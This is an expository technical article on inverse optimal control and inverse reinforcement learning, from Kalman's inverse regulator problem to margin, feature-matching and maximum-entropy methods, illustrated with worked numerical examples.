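# Inferring the objectives of interacting agents: inverse optimal control, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from demonstration

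## What does it mean to recover an objective from behaviour?

Inverse optimal control, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from demonstration are overlapping fields that study how to learn from recorded behaviour, such as the paths of cars through traffic, a pilot's handling of a helicopter or the movements of a human arm. In the first two, researchers try to infer the objective behind the behaviour, which is a numerical measure of how the driver or pilot trades off competing aims. Learning from demonstration includes both of these fields, along with simpler methods that copy the behaviour without inferring its purpose. The subject grew out of control engineering and machine learning, and it borrows from game theory when several agents affect one another.

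### States, actions and objectives

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a machine. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as a car's position and speed. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. This rule may be exact, like the equations of a pendulum, or give only probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, and of actions if they were recorded.

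The objective ranks trajectories. Control engineers usually write it as a cost, which the agent keeps small, and machine-learning researchers as a reward, which the agent makes large; a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Costs and rewards add up over time, and many models discount the later ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total from time t onwards is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

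so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 7.29 now.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted total reward. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) explains that when every part is known and the states are few, dynamic programming can compute such a policy from the equations that link each state's value to the values of the states after it. Otherwise, reinforcement learning estimates one through trial and error.

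Recovering an objective from behaviour is the inverse of the forward problem, which is to work out what behaviour an objective produces. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains recorded trajectories of an "expert" (the conventional word for the observed agent), given a Markov decision process with the reward removed. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Adams and colleagues, he wrote that the observer needs a model of the environment, measurements of the information reaching the agent, and measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances. Varying circumstances matter because an agent seen in only one situation reveals rather little about its objective, as a small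 example shows.

### One observation, worked through

A machine has drifted 4 units from its target. Its operator sees the error x = 4 and applies a correction u, after which the error is x + u. The operator dislikes both leftover error and effort, and picks u to minimise

q(x + u)² + u²

where q is the weight of squared error relative to squared effort. For the forward problem, set the derivative with respect to u to zero: 2q(x + u) + 2u = 0, which gives u = −qx/(1 + q). With q = 1 the operator removes half the error, so u = −2. With q = 3 the operator removes three quarters of it.

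Suppose an observer knows the form of the cost but not q. The observer sees x = 4 and u = −2, substitutes them into the same equation, 2q(4 − 2) + 2(−2) = 0, and finds q = 1. If the correction had been −3, the observer would have found q = 3.

If the observer had put an unknown weight on each term, a(x + u)² + bu², the equation would have given only a = b, so weights of 50 and 50 would fit as well as 1 and 1. Multiplying the whole cost by 50 raises the operator's total from 8 to 400, but it raises the total for every other correction by the same factor, so the best correction doesn't change. The observer can therefore infer the ratio of the weights from behaviour, but not their absolute size. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, face the same limit in the linear quadratic regulator, the standard control problem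 with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and fix the scale by convention. Here, writing the effort term as plain u² fixes the scale. Scale is the mildest of the ambiguities. A cost of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal.

Behavioural cloning, the basic method of copying, fits a policy to pairs of states and actions, and here it has only one pair. If the analyst assumes a correction proportional to the error, the fitted rule is u = −x/2. But "always apply −2" fits the single data point just as well, and only data from other states could distinguish the two rules. Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning infer the ratio q = 1, which implies u = −x/2 for every x. The rule extends to other states because of the assumed form of the cost, not because of the data.

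So far the copied rule and the inferred cost lead to the same actions, but the actions differ when the dynamics change. Suppose someone fits a motor three times as strong, so that a correction u now leaves an error of x + 3u. At x = 4, the copied rule still gives u = −2, which overshoots to an error of −2 and has a cost of 8. Minimising the inferred cost under the new dynamics gives u = −1.2, an error of 0.4 and a cost of 1.6.

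A device wired to apply minus half of any error, with no cost function inside it, would have left the same record. For such a device, q = 1 correctly summarises the behaviour under the old motor but wrongly predicts it under the new one, because the device would go on applying −2. An inferred objective is a claim that the agent acts as if it were optimising something. The claim goes beyond the data by predicting how the agent will act when circumstances change.

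### Three traditions and their untidy names

The control tradition goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a given linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. It typically starts with a physical system and a trusted model of it. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) is a typical example. It takes the dynamics as known and the cost as a weighted sum of known features (measurable quantities such as squared error or effort), so only the weights have to be found. The table compares this tradition with inverse reinforcement learning and with the form of learning from demonstration that simply copies behaviour.

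| | Inverse optimal control | Inverse reinforcement learning | Learning from demonstration by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Control theory; Kalman, 1964 | Machine learning; Russell, 1998 | Robotics and machine learning; attempts to mimic human operators |
| Taken as known | Usually the dynamics and the form of the cost | States, actions and, in the classical version, transition probabilities; usually the form of the reward | The form of the policy |
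| Data | A control law or trajectories | A whole policy or trajectories | State-action pairs |
| Output | Cost weights, up to scale | A reward function | A policy |
| Result in the example | q = 1 | q = 1 | u = −x/2 |
| Typical use | Modelling the trade-offs in movement and control | Predicting an agent, or training a machine on the inferred reward | Repeating a task under conditions like those of the demonstrations |

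The literature doesn't separate these terms as neatly as the columns do. "Learning from demonstration" is the widest term, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use it interchangeably with "imitation learning" and "apprenticeship learning". Adams and colleagues also treat "imitation learning" as a synonym, but reserve "apprenticeship learning" for methods whose final goal is a policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, uses "apprenticeship learning" for a particular algorithm that infers rewards along the way.

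Many authors do not distinguish inverse optimal control from inverse reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues introduce the first as "also known as" the second, and Gammelli and colleagues give both names to a single approach. The two used to differ. According to Adams and colleagues, early control-theoretic work was about stability more than optimality, and it started from a mathematical function that certifies a stable controller, whereas inverse reinforcement learning started from demonstrations. They place the merger around 2012, when control researchers began to use observed trajectories instead.

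Those who still separate the two do so either by the type of model or by how the dynamics are handled. Adams and colleagues, despite the merger, call inverse optimal control "essentially the continuous version", with a state-space model (equations for how the state evolves) in place of a Markov decision process. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* covers the inference of constraints, tie inverse optimal control to dynamics that the analyst knows or estimates, while methods built on reinforcement learning can work without known or estimated dynamics.

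Both descriptions fit the typical work in each field, but they fail as definitions. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first published algorithms for the reward problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. These algorithms needed the transition probabilities, and Ng and Russell tried them on continuous problems as well as discrete ones. Conversely, Yu and Ni call their work inverse optimal control, yet they recover unknown dynamics together with the cost. Arora and Doshi even describe the output of inverse optimal control as a function from states to actions, which nearly everyone else would call a policy. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a further name, inverse optimization, for the general task of inferring objective parameters from observed decisions, and treats inverse reinforcement learning as one case. A paper's title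 is therefore a poor guide to its method, and it is more informative to look at what the method assumes is known and what it outputs.

### When someone else is choosing too

In the example, only the operator's own correction changed the error. But when car A is on a freeway and car B is coming down the ramp, the best speed for each driver depends on what the other does. This is a game, a situation in which several players each have their own objective and the outcomes depend on everyone's actions. It is a dynamic game when the players act repeatedly over time on a shared state, which here is the positions and speeds of both cars.

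A player's best action in a game depends on what the others choose, so the usual substitute for optimality is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose two drivers, A and B, must each either go ahead or give way. If both go, each receives a penalty of 10. If both give way, each receives a penalty of 3 for the delay. If only one goes, that driver's penalty is 0 and the other's is 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for A to go and B to give way, because B would raise its own penalty from 1 to 10 by going, and A would raise its own from 0 to 3 by giving way. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for B to go and A to give way.

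Someone who watched only car B would see a driver slow down at the end of a ramp and might infer a taste for driving slowly. The costs above contain no such taste: had A given way, B would have gone. To read B's objective correctly, the observer has to account for A. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, put the inverse problem for several agents in these terms. The observer looks for one cost per player such that the recorded behaviour, taken together, is an equilibrium. (They also think an exact Nash equilibrium asks too much of human drivers, and use a noisy relative of it.)

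### Why anyone wants the objectives

Prediction is the most direct use of a recovered objective. Arora and Doshi list applications to taxi routes, pedestrians and the rounds of patrollers whom an intruder wants to evade. In tests on recorded traffic, Mehr and colleagues predicted drivers' behaviour more accurately when they took interactions between drivers into account when inferring their objectives than when they treated each driver in isolation. Their predictions came close to those of an established car-following model that experts had designed by hand.

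A second reason to infer an objective is that it can transfer to new conditions, as the example of the stronger motor showed. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot infers a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through an intersection the expert never visited, whereas a robot that copied the expert's turns would have no basis for choosing one there. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that controllers built from an inferred cost coped better than cloned ones with unfamiliar states and with errors in the modelled dynamics on the benchmark problem of balancing an inverted pendulum.

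Transfer works only as far as the inferred objective has the right form, though. Liu and colleagues construct a case that can be illustrated with numbers. An expert always takes a route worth 9 and avoids one worth 10 that runs through a certain spot. Either a penalty of 1.5 for entering the spot or a ban on entering it would explain this. Then the value of the expert's usual route drops to 8. Under the penalty, the avoided route is now the better choice, at 8.5, but under the ban it is still closed. Both explanations fit the original data equally well, but if the expert was following a ban, a robot that inferred a penalty would drive through the forbidden spot.

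For researchers who study people and animals, the objective is itself the finding. One of the original purposes Ng and Russell gave for inverse reinforcement learning was to determine what reward "a natural system" is optimising. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast learning "why" an expert behaves in a certain way with copying "how" the expert behaves. But as the wired device shows, a good fit to past behaviour does not establish that the fitted cost is the reason for it.

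Finally, engineers want to infer objectives because writing them by hand goes wrong. For the merging car, Arora and Doshi try a reward of +1 for actions that bring the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for actions that drive them apart. Matching speeds is one part of a good merge, but this reward leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and each such omission requires another round of tuning. Demonstrations can replace some of that work. In a well-known application they describe, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. Others have used recordings of people walking to teach robots to move through a crowd without collisions, where the people being avoided are also choosing where to step.

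## When is an observed controller optimal for some cost?

By the early 1960s, control engineers could solve the forward problem exactly for the linear quadratic regulator: once they had chosen the cost weights, a computer found the best controller. Choosing the weights was harder. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, describe designers who tried one set of weights after another until the resulting controller looked good, which made the designers' own judgment the real criterion. Kalman (1964) started from the controller instead, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*

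Without restrictions the question is trivial, because every controller, even an unstable one, minimises some cost. Kalman therefore assumed linear dynamics with constant coefficients, a single control input, a constant linear feedback law, full measurement of the state and a quadratic cost. He also required the system to be controllable (the input can steer the state anywhere) and observable (every state variable affects the output). *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) calls Kalman's study the first published on the inverse problem and reports that he also assumed the feedback law makes the system stable.

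### The smallest case

Take an error x that grows by itself unless a control u pushes it back:

dx/dt = x + u

With the law u = −kx, the error follows dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so it decays to zero when k > 1. The cost is the integral of qx² + u² over all future time, with the weight on effort again fixed at 1.

Let px² be the lowest total cost that any controller can achieve from x. At each moment the best control minimises the cost being paid now plus the rate of change of the cost still to come, and at the optimum these two cancel:

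0 = min over u of [qx² + u² + 2px(x + u)]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −px, so k = p. Substituting this back gives q + 2p − p² = 0, which is the Riccati equation for this system. Hence

q = k(k − 2)

An observer who sees k = 3 infers q = 3. The value k = −1 also gives q = 3, but it makes the error grow, so the stability requirement rules it out. An observer who sees k = 1.5 gets q = −0.75, which would mean that error lowers the cost. This controller stabilises the system, but no non-negative q makes it optimal.

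The totals for an error that starts at x = 1 show why. With k = 1.5, the total squared effort is 2.25 and the total squared error is 1. With k = 2, they are 2 and 0.5. The gentler controller pushes less hard, but for so much longer that both totals are higher, so nobody who wanted to keep both low would choose it. Raising k from 2 to 3 trades more effort (2.25) for less error (0.25), and k = 3 is the best choice when the weight is q = 3.

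Kalman's general condition is that the return difference must be at least one in size at every frequency. He proved that, under his assumptions, a law meets this condition if and only if it is optimal for some quadratic cost. The return difference is found by cutting the feedback loop where the control enters the system and injecting a sine wave there. The wave passes through the system and the controller and returns to the cut with a different size and phase. The return difference is the injected wave minus the returned wave, divided by the injected wave. Feedback divides the effect of component variations by the return difference, so the condition means that feedback never makes those effects worse.

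In the example, the return difference at frequency ω is 1 + k/(iω − 1), and its squared size is

(ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1)

For a stabilising controller, this is at least one exactly when k ≥ 2, which is also when q = k(k − 2) is non-negative. At k = 3, the size is 2 at zero frequency and falls towards 1 as the frequency rises. At k = 1.5, it is 0.5 at zero frequency, so feedback doubles the effect of slow variations.

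Engineers could check the condition on a Nyquist plot, which they already drew to show a loop's response at all frequencies. The curve has to stay outside the circle of radius 1 around the point −1. Brockett (1977), in *Optimal Linear Systems*, says the result received much of its attention because it had this graphical form and because it partly confirmed existing engineering practice.

### Optimal among which costs?

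The conclusion about k = 1.5 holds only for costs of the form qx² + u². Brockett replaced the quadratic cost with polynomials in which effort has a higher even power. For the cost qx⁴ + u⁴, the same derivation gives q = k³(3k − 4), so k = 1.5 has the acceptable weight q ≈ 1.69. Fourth powers penalize large efforts far more than small ones, which favours a long, gentle push. In general, the forbidden circle shrinks as the power rises, from a diameter of 2 for quadratic costs towards 1. For the higher powers, staying outside the circle is necessary but not always sufficient.

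Another way to widen the family is to keep the cost quadratic but add a cross term, a multiple of state times control. Nguyen and Dao (2026) do this in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* because the standard cost cannot account for every stabilising controller. In the example, k = 1.5 is optimal for 1.25x² + 2xu + u². This cost equals (x + u)² + 0.25x², where x + u is dx/dt. A controller that looks irrational as a way of saving effort is therefore optimal for someone who dislikes error and rapid change. A finding that a controller is not optimal always depends on the chosen family of costs, and a finding that it is optimal is less informative when that family is wider.

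Even within the quadratic family, the answer is often a whole set of costs. Yokoyama reviews an example by Suga in which the control sets the acceleration of an object with position y₁ and velocity y₂. The law u = −(y₁ + √3 y₂) is optimal for

y₁² + αy₁y₂ + y₂² + u²

for every value of α. Position times velocity is the rate of change of y₁²/2, so over a run that ends at rest at the origin, the middle term adds up to −αy₁²/2 evaluated at the starting position. No control can change the starting position, so the term changes the total cost but leaves the best control as it was. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for two cost functions to produce the same optimal law when the dynamics are fixed.

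### An early test on human operators

Obermayer and Muckler applied the idea to people within a year of Kalman's paper. They used linear models that other researchers had fitted to experiments in which a person watched an error on a display and moved a control to keep it small. They combined each model with the dynamics of the machine being controlled, treated the result as a feedback law, and wrote a computer program that solved the Riccati equation for the cost weights. They fixed the weight on control at 1 and the weights on all cross-products of state variables at 0. They also left out the person's reaction delay, which the theory could not handle.

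For a first-order system whose error decays at rate a, they obtained Q = K(K + 2a), which is the formula above with a = −1. When K is large compared with 2a, a constant Q implies a roughly constant K, which here is the operator's gain multiplied by bandwidth. Earlier experiments had found that this product stayed about the same over a variety of tracking signals, and Obermayer and Muckler took this as an encouraging sign that operators were optimising something stable. This is weak evidence, because the formula cannot produce a negative weight when K and a are both positive, so the first-order cases could not have counted against the hypothesis.

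Many of the higher-order cases did produce negative weights. In all eight models from a 1963 study of pilots, the weight on the third state variable was negative, as though the pilots preferred that variable to be far from zero. Obermayer and Muckler did not conclude that the pilots were irrational, because the fitted models fed back fewer variables than the full state, which breaks one of Kalman's assumptions. The pilots might have been responding to the missing variables too weakly for the fit to detect. When Obermayer and Muckler added a moderate response to the missing variable in one model, the weights became positive. A non-quadratic objective, such as the absolute size of the error, could also explain the negative weights.

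They judged the data inconclusive, which seems right given that most conditions had only one subject. They also criticised the experiments' vague instructions, which asked subjects to keep the error down without saying how much effort or unsteadiness was acceptable. Different subjects may therefore have been pursuing different objectives.

### Working from recorded trajectories

The 1965 study inferred the cost from a fitted feedback law, so any error in the fit carries over to the cost. In the scalar example, a true weight of q = 0.1 gives k of about 2.05. If the observer estimates k as 1.98, which is less than 4% too low, the inferred weight is −0.04 and an optimal controller appears not to be optimal for any allowed cost. Many systems also have no simple feedback law to fit, because their dynamics are nonlinear or their actions have limits. Later methods therefore estimate the cost directly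 from trajectories, usually as a weighted sum of known features.

Most of this work uses one of three procedures. The operator from the start of the report, who corrects a machine's error to minimise q(x + u)² + u², can illustrate how they differ. The true weight is q = 1, so at x = 4 the operator applies u = −2. A faulty sensor records the correction twice, once as −1 and once as −3.

Bilevel search, which Mombaur and colleagues applied to human walking in 2010, has two nested loops. The outer loop chooses weights, and the inner loop solves the forward problem for those weights to predict the behaviour. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between the predicted and recorded behaviour. With q = 0.5, the predicted correction is −1.33 and the sum of squared errors is 2.89. With q = 3, the prediction is −3 and the sum is 4. The best value is q = 1, which predicts −2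 and has a sum of 2. The method has to solve a complete optimal control problem for every set of weights it tries, and the outer loop can settle on weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

Albrecht and colleagues (2011) removed the inner loop by writing the optimality conditions into the problem as constraints. A single optimisation finds both the weights and a fitted trajectory, which must satisfy these conditions while staying as close as possible to the recorded one. In the example, the constraint is q(x + u) + u = 0 for the fitted u, and the answer is again q = 1. The two approaches agree here because the cost has only one stationary point. In a nonlinear problem, a trajectory that is not optimal can also satisfy the conditions, and the solver may return it.

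Residual methods, which Keshavarz and colleagues introduced for convex problems in 2011, substitute the recorded data into the optimality conditions and choose the weights that bring the results closest to zero, without reconstructing the trajectory. The two records give residuals of 3q − 1 and q − 3, and the sum of their squares is smallest at q = 0.6. The calculation remains easy in larger problems because the conditions are linear in both the weights and the multipliers, the extra unknowns that tie the states to the dynamics. The weights must be normalised in some way to rule out the all-zero cost.

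The estimate of 0.6 is wrong, and more records of the same quality would not improve it. The noisy correction appears twice in the condition, as effort and in the leftover error, so the noise does not average out, whereas it would in a method that compares predicted with recorded corrections.

| | Bilevel search | Conditions as constraints | Residual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex? | Not in general | Not in general, because unknown weights multiply unknown states and actions | Yes, if the cost is linear in the weights and the data are complete |
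| Needs recorded actions? | No, it can compare states alone | No, missing actions become unknowns | Yes, unless the known dynamics reveal them |
| Effect of recording noise | Averages out if the model is right | Averages out if the model is right | Can bias the weights |
| Estimate in the example (true value 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The noise in the example comes from the sensor. If the operator had really applied −1 and then −3, a model of inconsistent choice, such as the maximum-entropy model used in inverse reinforcement learning, would describe the situation better.

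Convexity is easily lost when data are missing. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again from the new state. An observer sees only the first action of each plan. The optimality conditions apply to the whole plan, so the unseen actions become unknowns that multiply the unknown cost weights. The observer must therefore solve a system of polynomial equations, even though the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.

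Noise causes a different problem when a method requires the conditions to hold exactly. Nguyen and Dao first estimate the demonstrator's feedback law and the resulting motion by least squares. If these estimates are perfect, the remaining conditions are linear in the cost matrix and in the matrix version of p, and a standard convex solver finds a cost that fits. Errors in the estimates can leave the conditions with no solution, as with k = 1.98 above. Nguyen and Dao therefore minimise the squared violations of the conditions, which keeps the problem convex and always yields a usable cost.

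### Unknown dynamics

The methods so far require the observer to know how the system responds to the controls. Recent work on linear systems drops that assumption. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) start from a single trajectory of an optimal linear quadratic controller, without knowing the dynamics or the objective's weights. Posed directly, this is a bilevel search over both. They instead estimate the feedback law by regressing the recorded actions on the states, then rewrite the remaining conditions as a convex problem. Their algorithm updates one block of unknowns at a time with an explicit formula. They prove that after k rounds it is within a constant divided by k of the rewritten problem's optimal value, which they believe is the first explicit convergence rate for model-free inverse optimal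 control.

Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm against Pontryagin differentiable programming, a general gradient-based method that has to solve a forward problem at every step. On one simulated system with three states and two controls, the new algorithm took 19 iterations and 0.3 seconds, while the general method took 2,000 iterations and 98.4 seconds. The error in the recovered feedback law was about 0.00014 for the new algorithm and 0.07 for the general method. Over 100 randomly generated systems, the accuracy advantage was much smaller. The new algorithm's median trajectory error was a little under half that of the general method, and it was more accurate in 72 of the 100 systems. The test suited the specialised algorithm, since every demonstrator was exactly linear quadratic and the simulated records contained no noise. Yu and colleagues leave noisy and imperfect demonstrations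 to future work.

Their guarantee is of convergence to a model that reproduces the behaviour, which need not be the true model. Suppose the scalar controller with k = 3 leaves a record in which u = −3x and the error shrinks according to dx/dt = −2x. Both the original system, dx/dt = x + u with q = 3, and a different one, dx/dt = 0.25x + 0.75u with q = 7, fit this record exactly. If the motor is then made three times as strong, the controller should switch to k ≈ 2.10 under the first system and k ≈ 2.76 under the second. An observer who doesn't know the dynamics cannot tell from this record which system is correct, however long the record is, because u is always the same multiple of x.

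Yu and Ni show how a deadline can resolve the ambiguity. When a task ends at a fixed time, the optimal feedback usually changes as the end approaches, since late corrections have less time to reduce the total cost. Suppose the controller first uses a gain of k = 2.5 and the error shrinks at 1.5 times its size per unit of time, and later it uses k = 1 and the error stays constant. If the dynamics are dx/dt = ax + bu, then a − 2.5b = −1.5 and a − b = 0, so a and b must both equal 1, which rules out the rival system. Once the dynamics are known, the optimality conditions are linear in the cost weights, and a convex program recovers the weights without solving any forward problems.

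For larger systems, Yu and Ni prove that noise-free trajectories determine the dynamics, and the cost weights up to scale, under three measurable conditions. The starting states must be varied enough to reveal the feedback law, the feedback must change over time in every control direction, and no two allowed costs may satisfy the same optimality conditions. They also need to assume that the ratio between the weights on the final state and those on earlier states is known. Without this assumption, the ambiguity in Suga's example returns whenever there are fewer controls than state variables.

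With noisy samples, their estimates still converge to the true values as the data improve, but the error bounds grow rapidly when any of the three conditions is close to failing. A controller whose feedback barely changes until just before the deadline is therefore a poor source of data, even if the recording is long. For such controllers, Yu and Ni suggest using only the part of the recording in which the feedback varies, or combining recordings of tasks with different deadlines.

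## How does inverse reinforcement learning choose among the rewards that fit?

For a linear controller with a quadratic cost, a formula links the feedback law to the cost weights. Markov decision processes rarely have such a formula, because their states can be anything from rooms to road segments and their transitions can follow any probabilities. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test for whether a reward makes an observed policy optimal. Far too many rewards pass this test, and later methods differ mainly in how they handle the ambiguity.

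### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Suppose that the reward R depends only on the state, and number the actions in each state so that the observed policy always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the table under some other action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

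where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no switch to another action would lead to better states on average, so P₁V must be at least PₐV in every state. Substituting V gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because the left side is then zero. So does any reward that is the same in all states.

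Suppose an agent can go to room 1 or room 2 at every step and always goes to room 2. Always going to room 2 is worth R₂/(1 − γ), and going to room 1 once and to room 2 from then on is worth R₁ + γR₂/(1 − γ), so the inequality reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. The behaviour shows that room 2's reward is at least as high as room 1's, but not how much they differ. More data of the same kind would not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

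Ng and Russell's margin rule picks the reward under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the most, summed over all states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two additions that make this workable. The first is a limit on the size of each reward, without which the margin could grow forever. The second is a penalty λ on the total size of the rewards, which favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. A linear program then finds the reward efficiently.

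With a limit of 1 in the two-room example, the rule maximises 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). It gives R₁ = −1 and R₂ = 1 when λ is below 2, but zero for both rooms when λ is above 2, which is the answer the rule was meant to exclude. An agent with a faint preference for room 2 would behave exactly like one with a strong preference, so the analyst's settings determine the size of the gap between R₁ and R₂.

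### Matching performance without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who only wants to perform as well as the expert can leave the ambiguity unresolved. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s), such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of these features that it collects on average:

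μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's value is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the values of their policies differ by at most ε for every w whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. The true weights are among these, so the learner does nearly as well as the expert on the true reward, even though nobody has identified it.

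Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy. In each round, it looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. They proved that this takes a limited number of rounds and that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

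The final policy may be a mixture of policies. Suppose an expert driver's feature expectations are 6 for speed and 1 for close calls, and the algorithm has found a cautious policy with (4, 0) and a reckless one with (8, 2). Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between them gives (6, 1) on average, the same as the expert. The mixture therefore matches the expert's expected score under any weights. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, the two policies score 2 and 3, which average to the expert's 2.5. The guarantee covers only this average performance, so it holds even though the mixture doesn't drive like the expert on any trip. It weakens if the expert cares about something the features leave out.

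If the expert is imperfect, there may be no weights that make it better than every alternative, and the margin step can then return zero weights. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, describes a 2006 remedy called maximum margin planning, which lets the expert fall short of the required margin but penalizes any shortfall.

### Reading the size of a preference from inconsistent choices

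An agent's imperfection can also be informative. Suppose an agent makes the same trip many times, taking route A three-quarters of the time and route B the rest. A perfectly rational agent would mix the routes only if they were equally good, and would always take A if it were even slightly better. If we assume perfect rationality, we can therefore infer only which route is better or that they are equally good, not how much better one is.

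Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that better paths are exponentially more likely. For two routes with rewards r_A and r_B,

P(A)/P(B) = exp(r_A − r_B) = 3

so the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. The unit is the agent's own inconsistency: if the choices were ten times as noisy, a difference of 11 would produce the same record. The method also needs some inconsistency to work with. If the agent took A on every trip, a larger difference would always fit better, and the estimate would grow without limit.

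Ziebart and colleagues derived the model from feature matching. Many distributions over paths match the expert's average features, and most of them favour some paths for no reason found in the features. They choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows. Let f_ζ be the feature totals along path ζ and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

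−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Give the first constraint the multipliers θ and the second the multiplier ν. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + ν = 0. For deterministic dynamics, the solution is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all possible paths. The multipliers θ thus serve as the reward weights. To find them, maximise the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

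L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the features that the model expects. If the demonstrations contain more motorway miles than the model expects, the weight on motorway miles goes up. At the maximum the two agree, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies here. Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose starting weights θ.
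2. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state under the current weights.
3. Work forwards from the start to find how often the agent would visit each state, and add up the expected features.
4. Move θ in the direction of the gradient, and return to step 2 until the features match.

In the route example, let the only feature be 1 for route A and 0 for route B, so θ is the reward difference. At θ = 0, the model assigns A a probability of 0.5, and the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. With a step size of 4, θ moves to 1.00, then 1.08, then 1.09, and approaches 1.10. With deterministic dynamics, the likelihood has no lower peaks where this search could get stuck.

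Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described roads and turns by 22 features, trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% for maximum margin planning.

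The closest alternative, at 77.7%, was the best route under weights learned with a turn-by-turn model. This model applies the exponential formula to each turn separately, using the value of the best route after that turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share a first road before they fork. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3. Equal probabilities seem right if the three routes really are distinct. But if the fork only determines which side of a small park to pass, adding this trivial detail to the map raises the shared road's probability from 1/2 to 2/3 under the maximum-entropy model.

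### When outcomes depend partly on luck

Road networks are nearly deterministic. When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper uses an approximation that multiplies the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show how this approximation goes wrong in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a safe route always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a disaster worth −100.

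Without discounting, the safe path has weight e, or 2.72. The lucky shortcut has half that weight, 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut has a weight near zero. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost always gets lucky, which no agent could arrange. If only the two outcomes carry rewards, the predicted share of the shortcut is at least a third whatever their values, so the model cannot fit an agent that sensibly avoids the shortcut.

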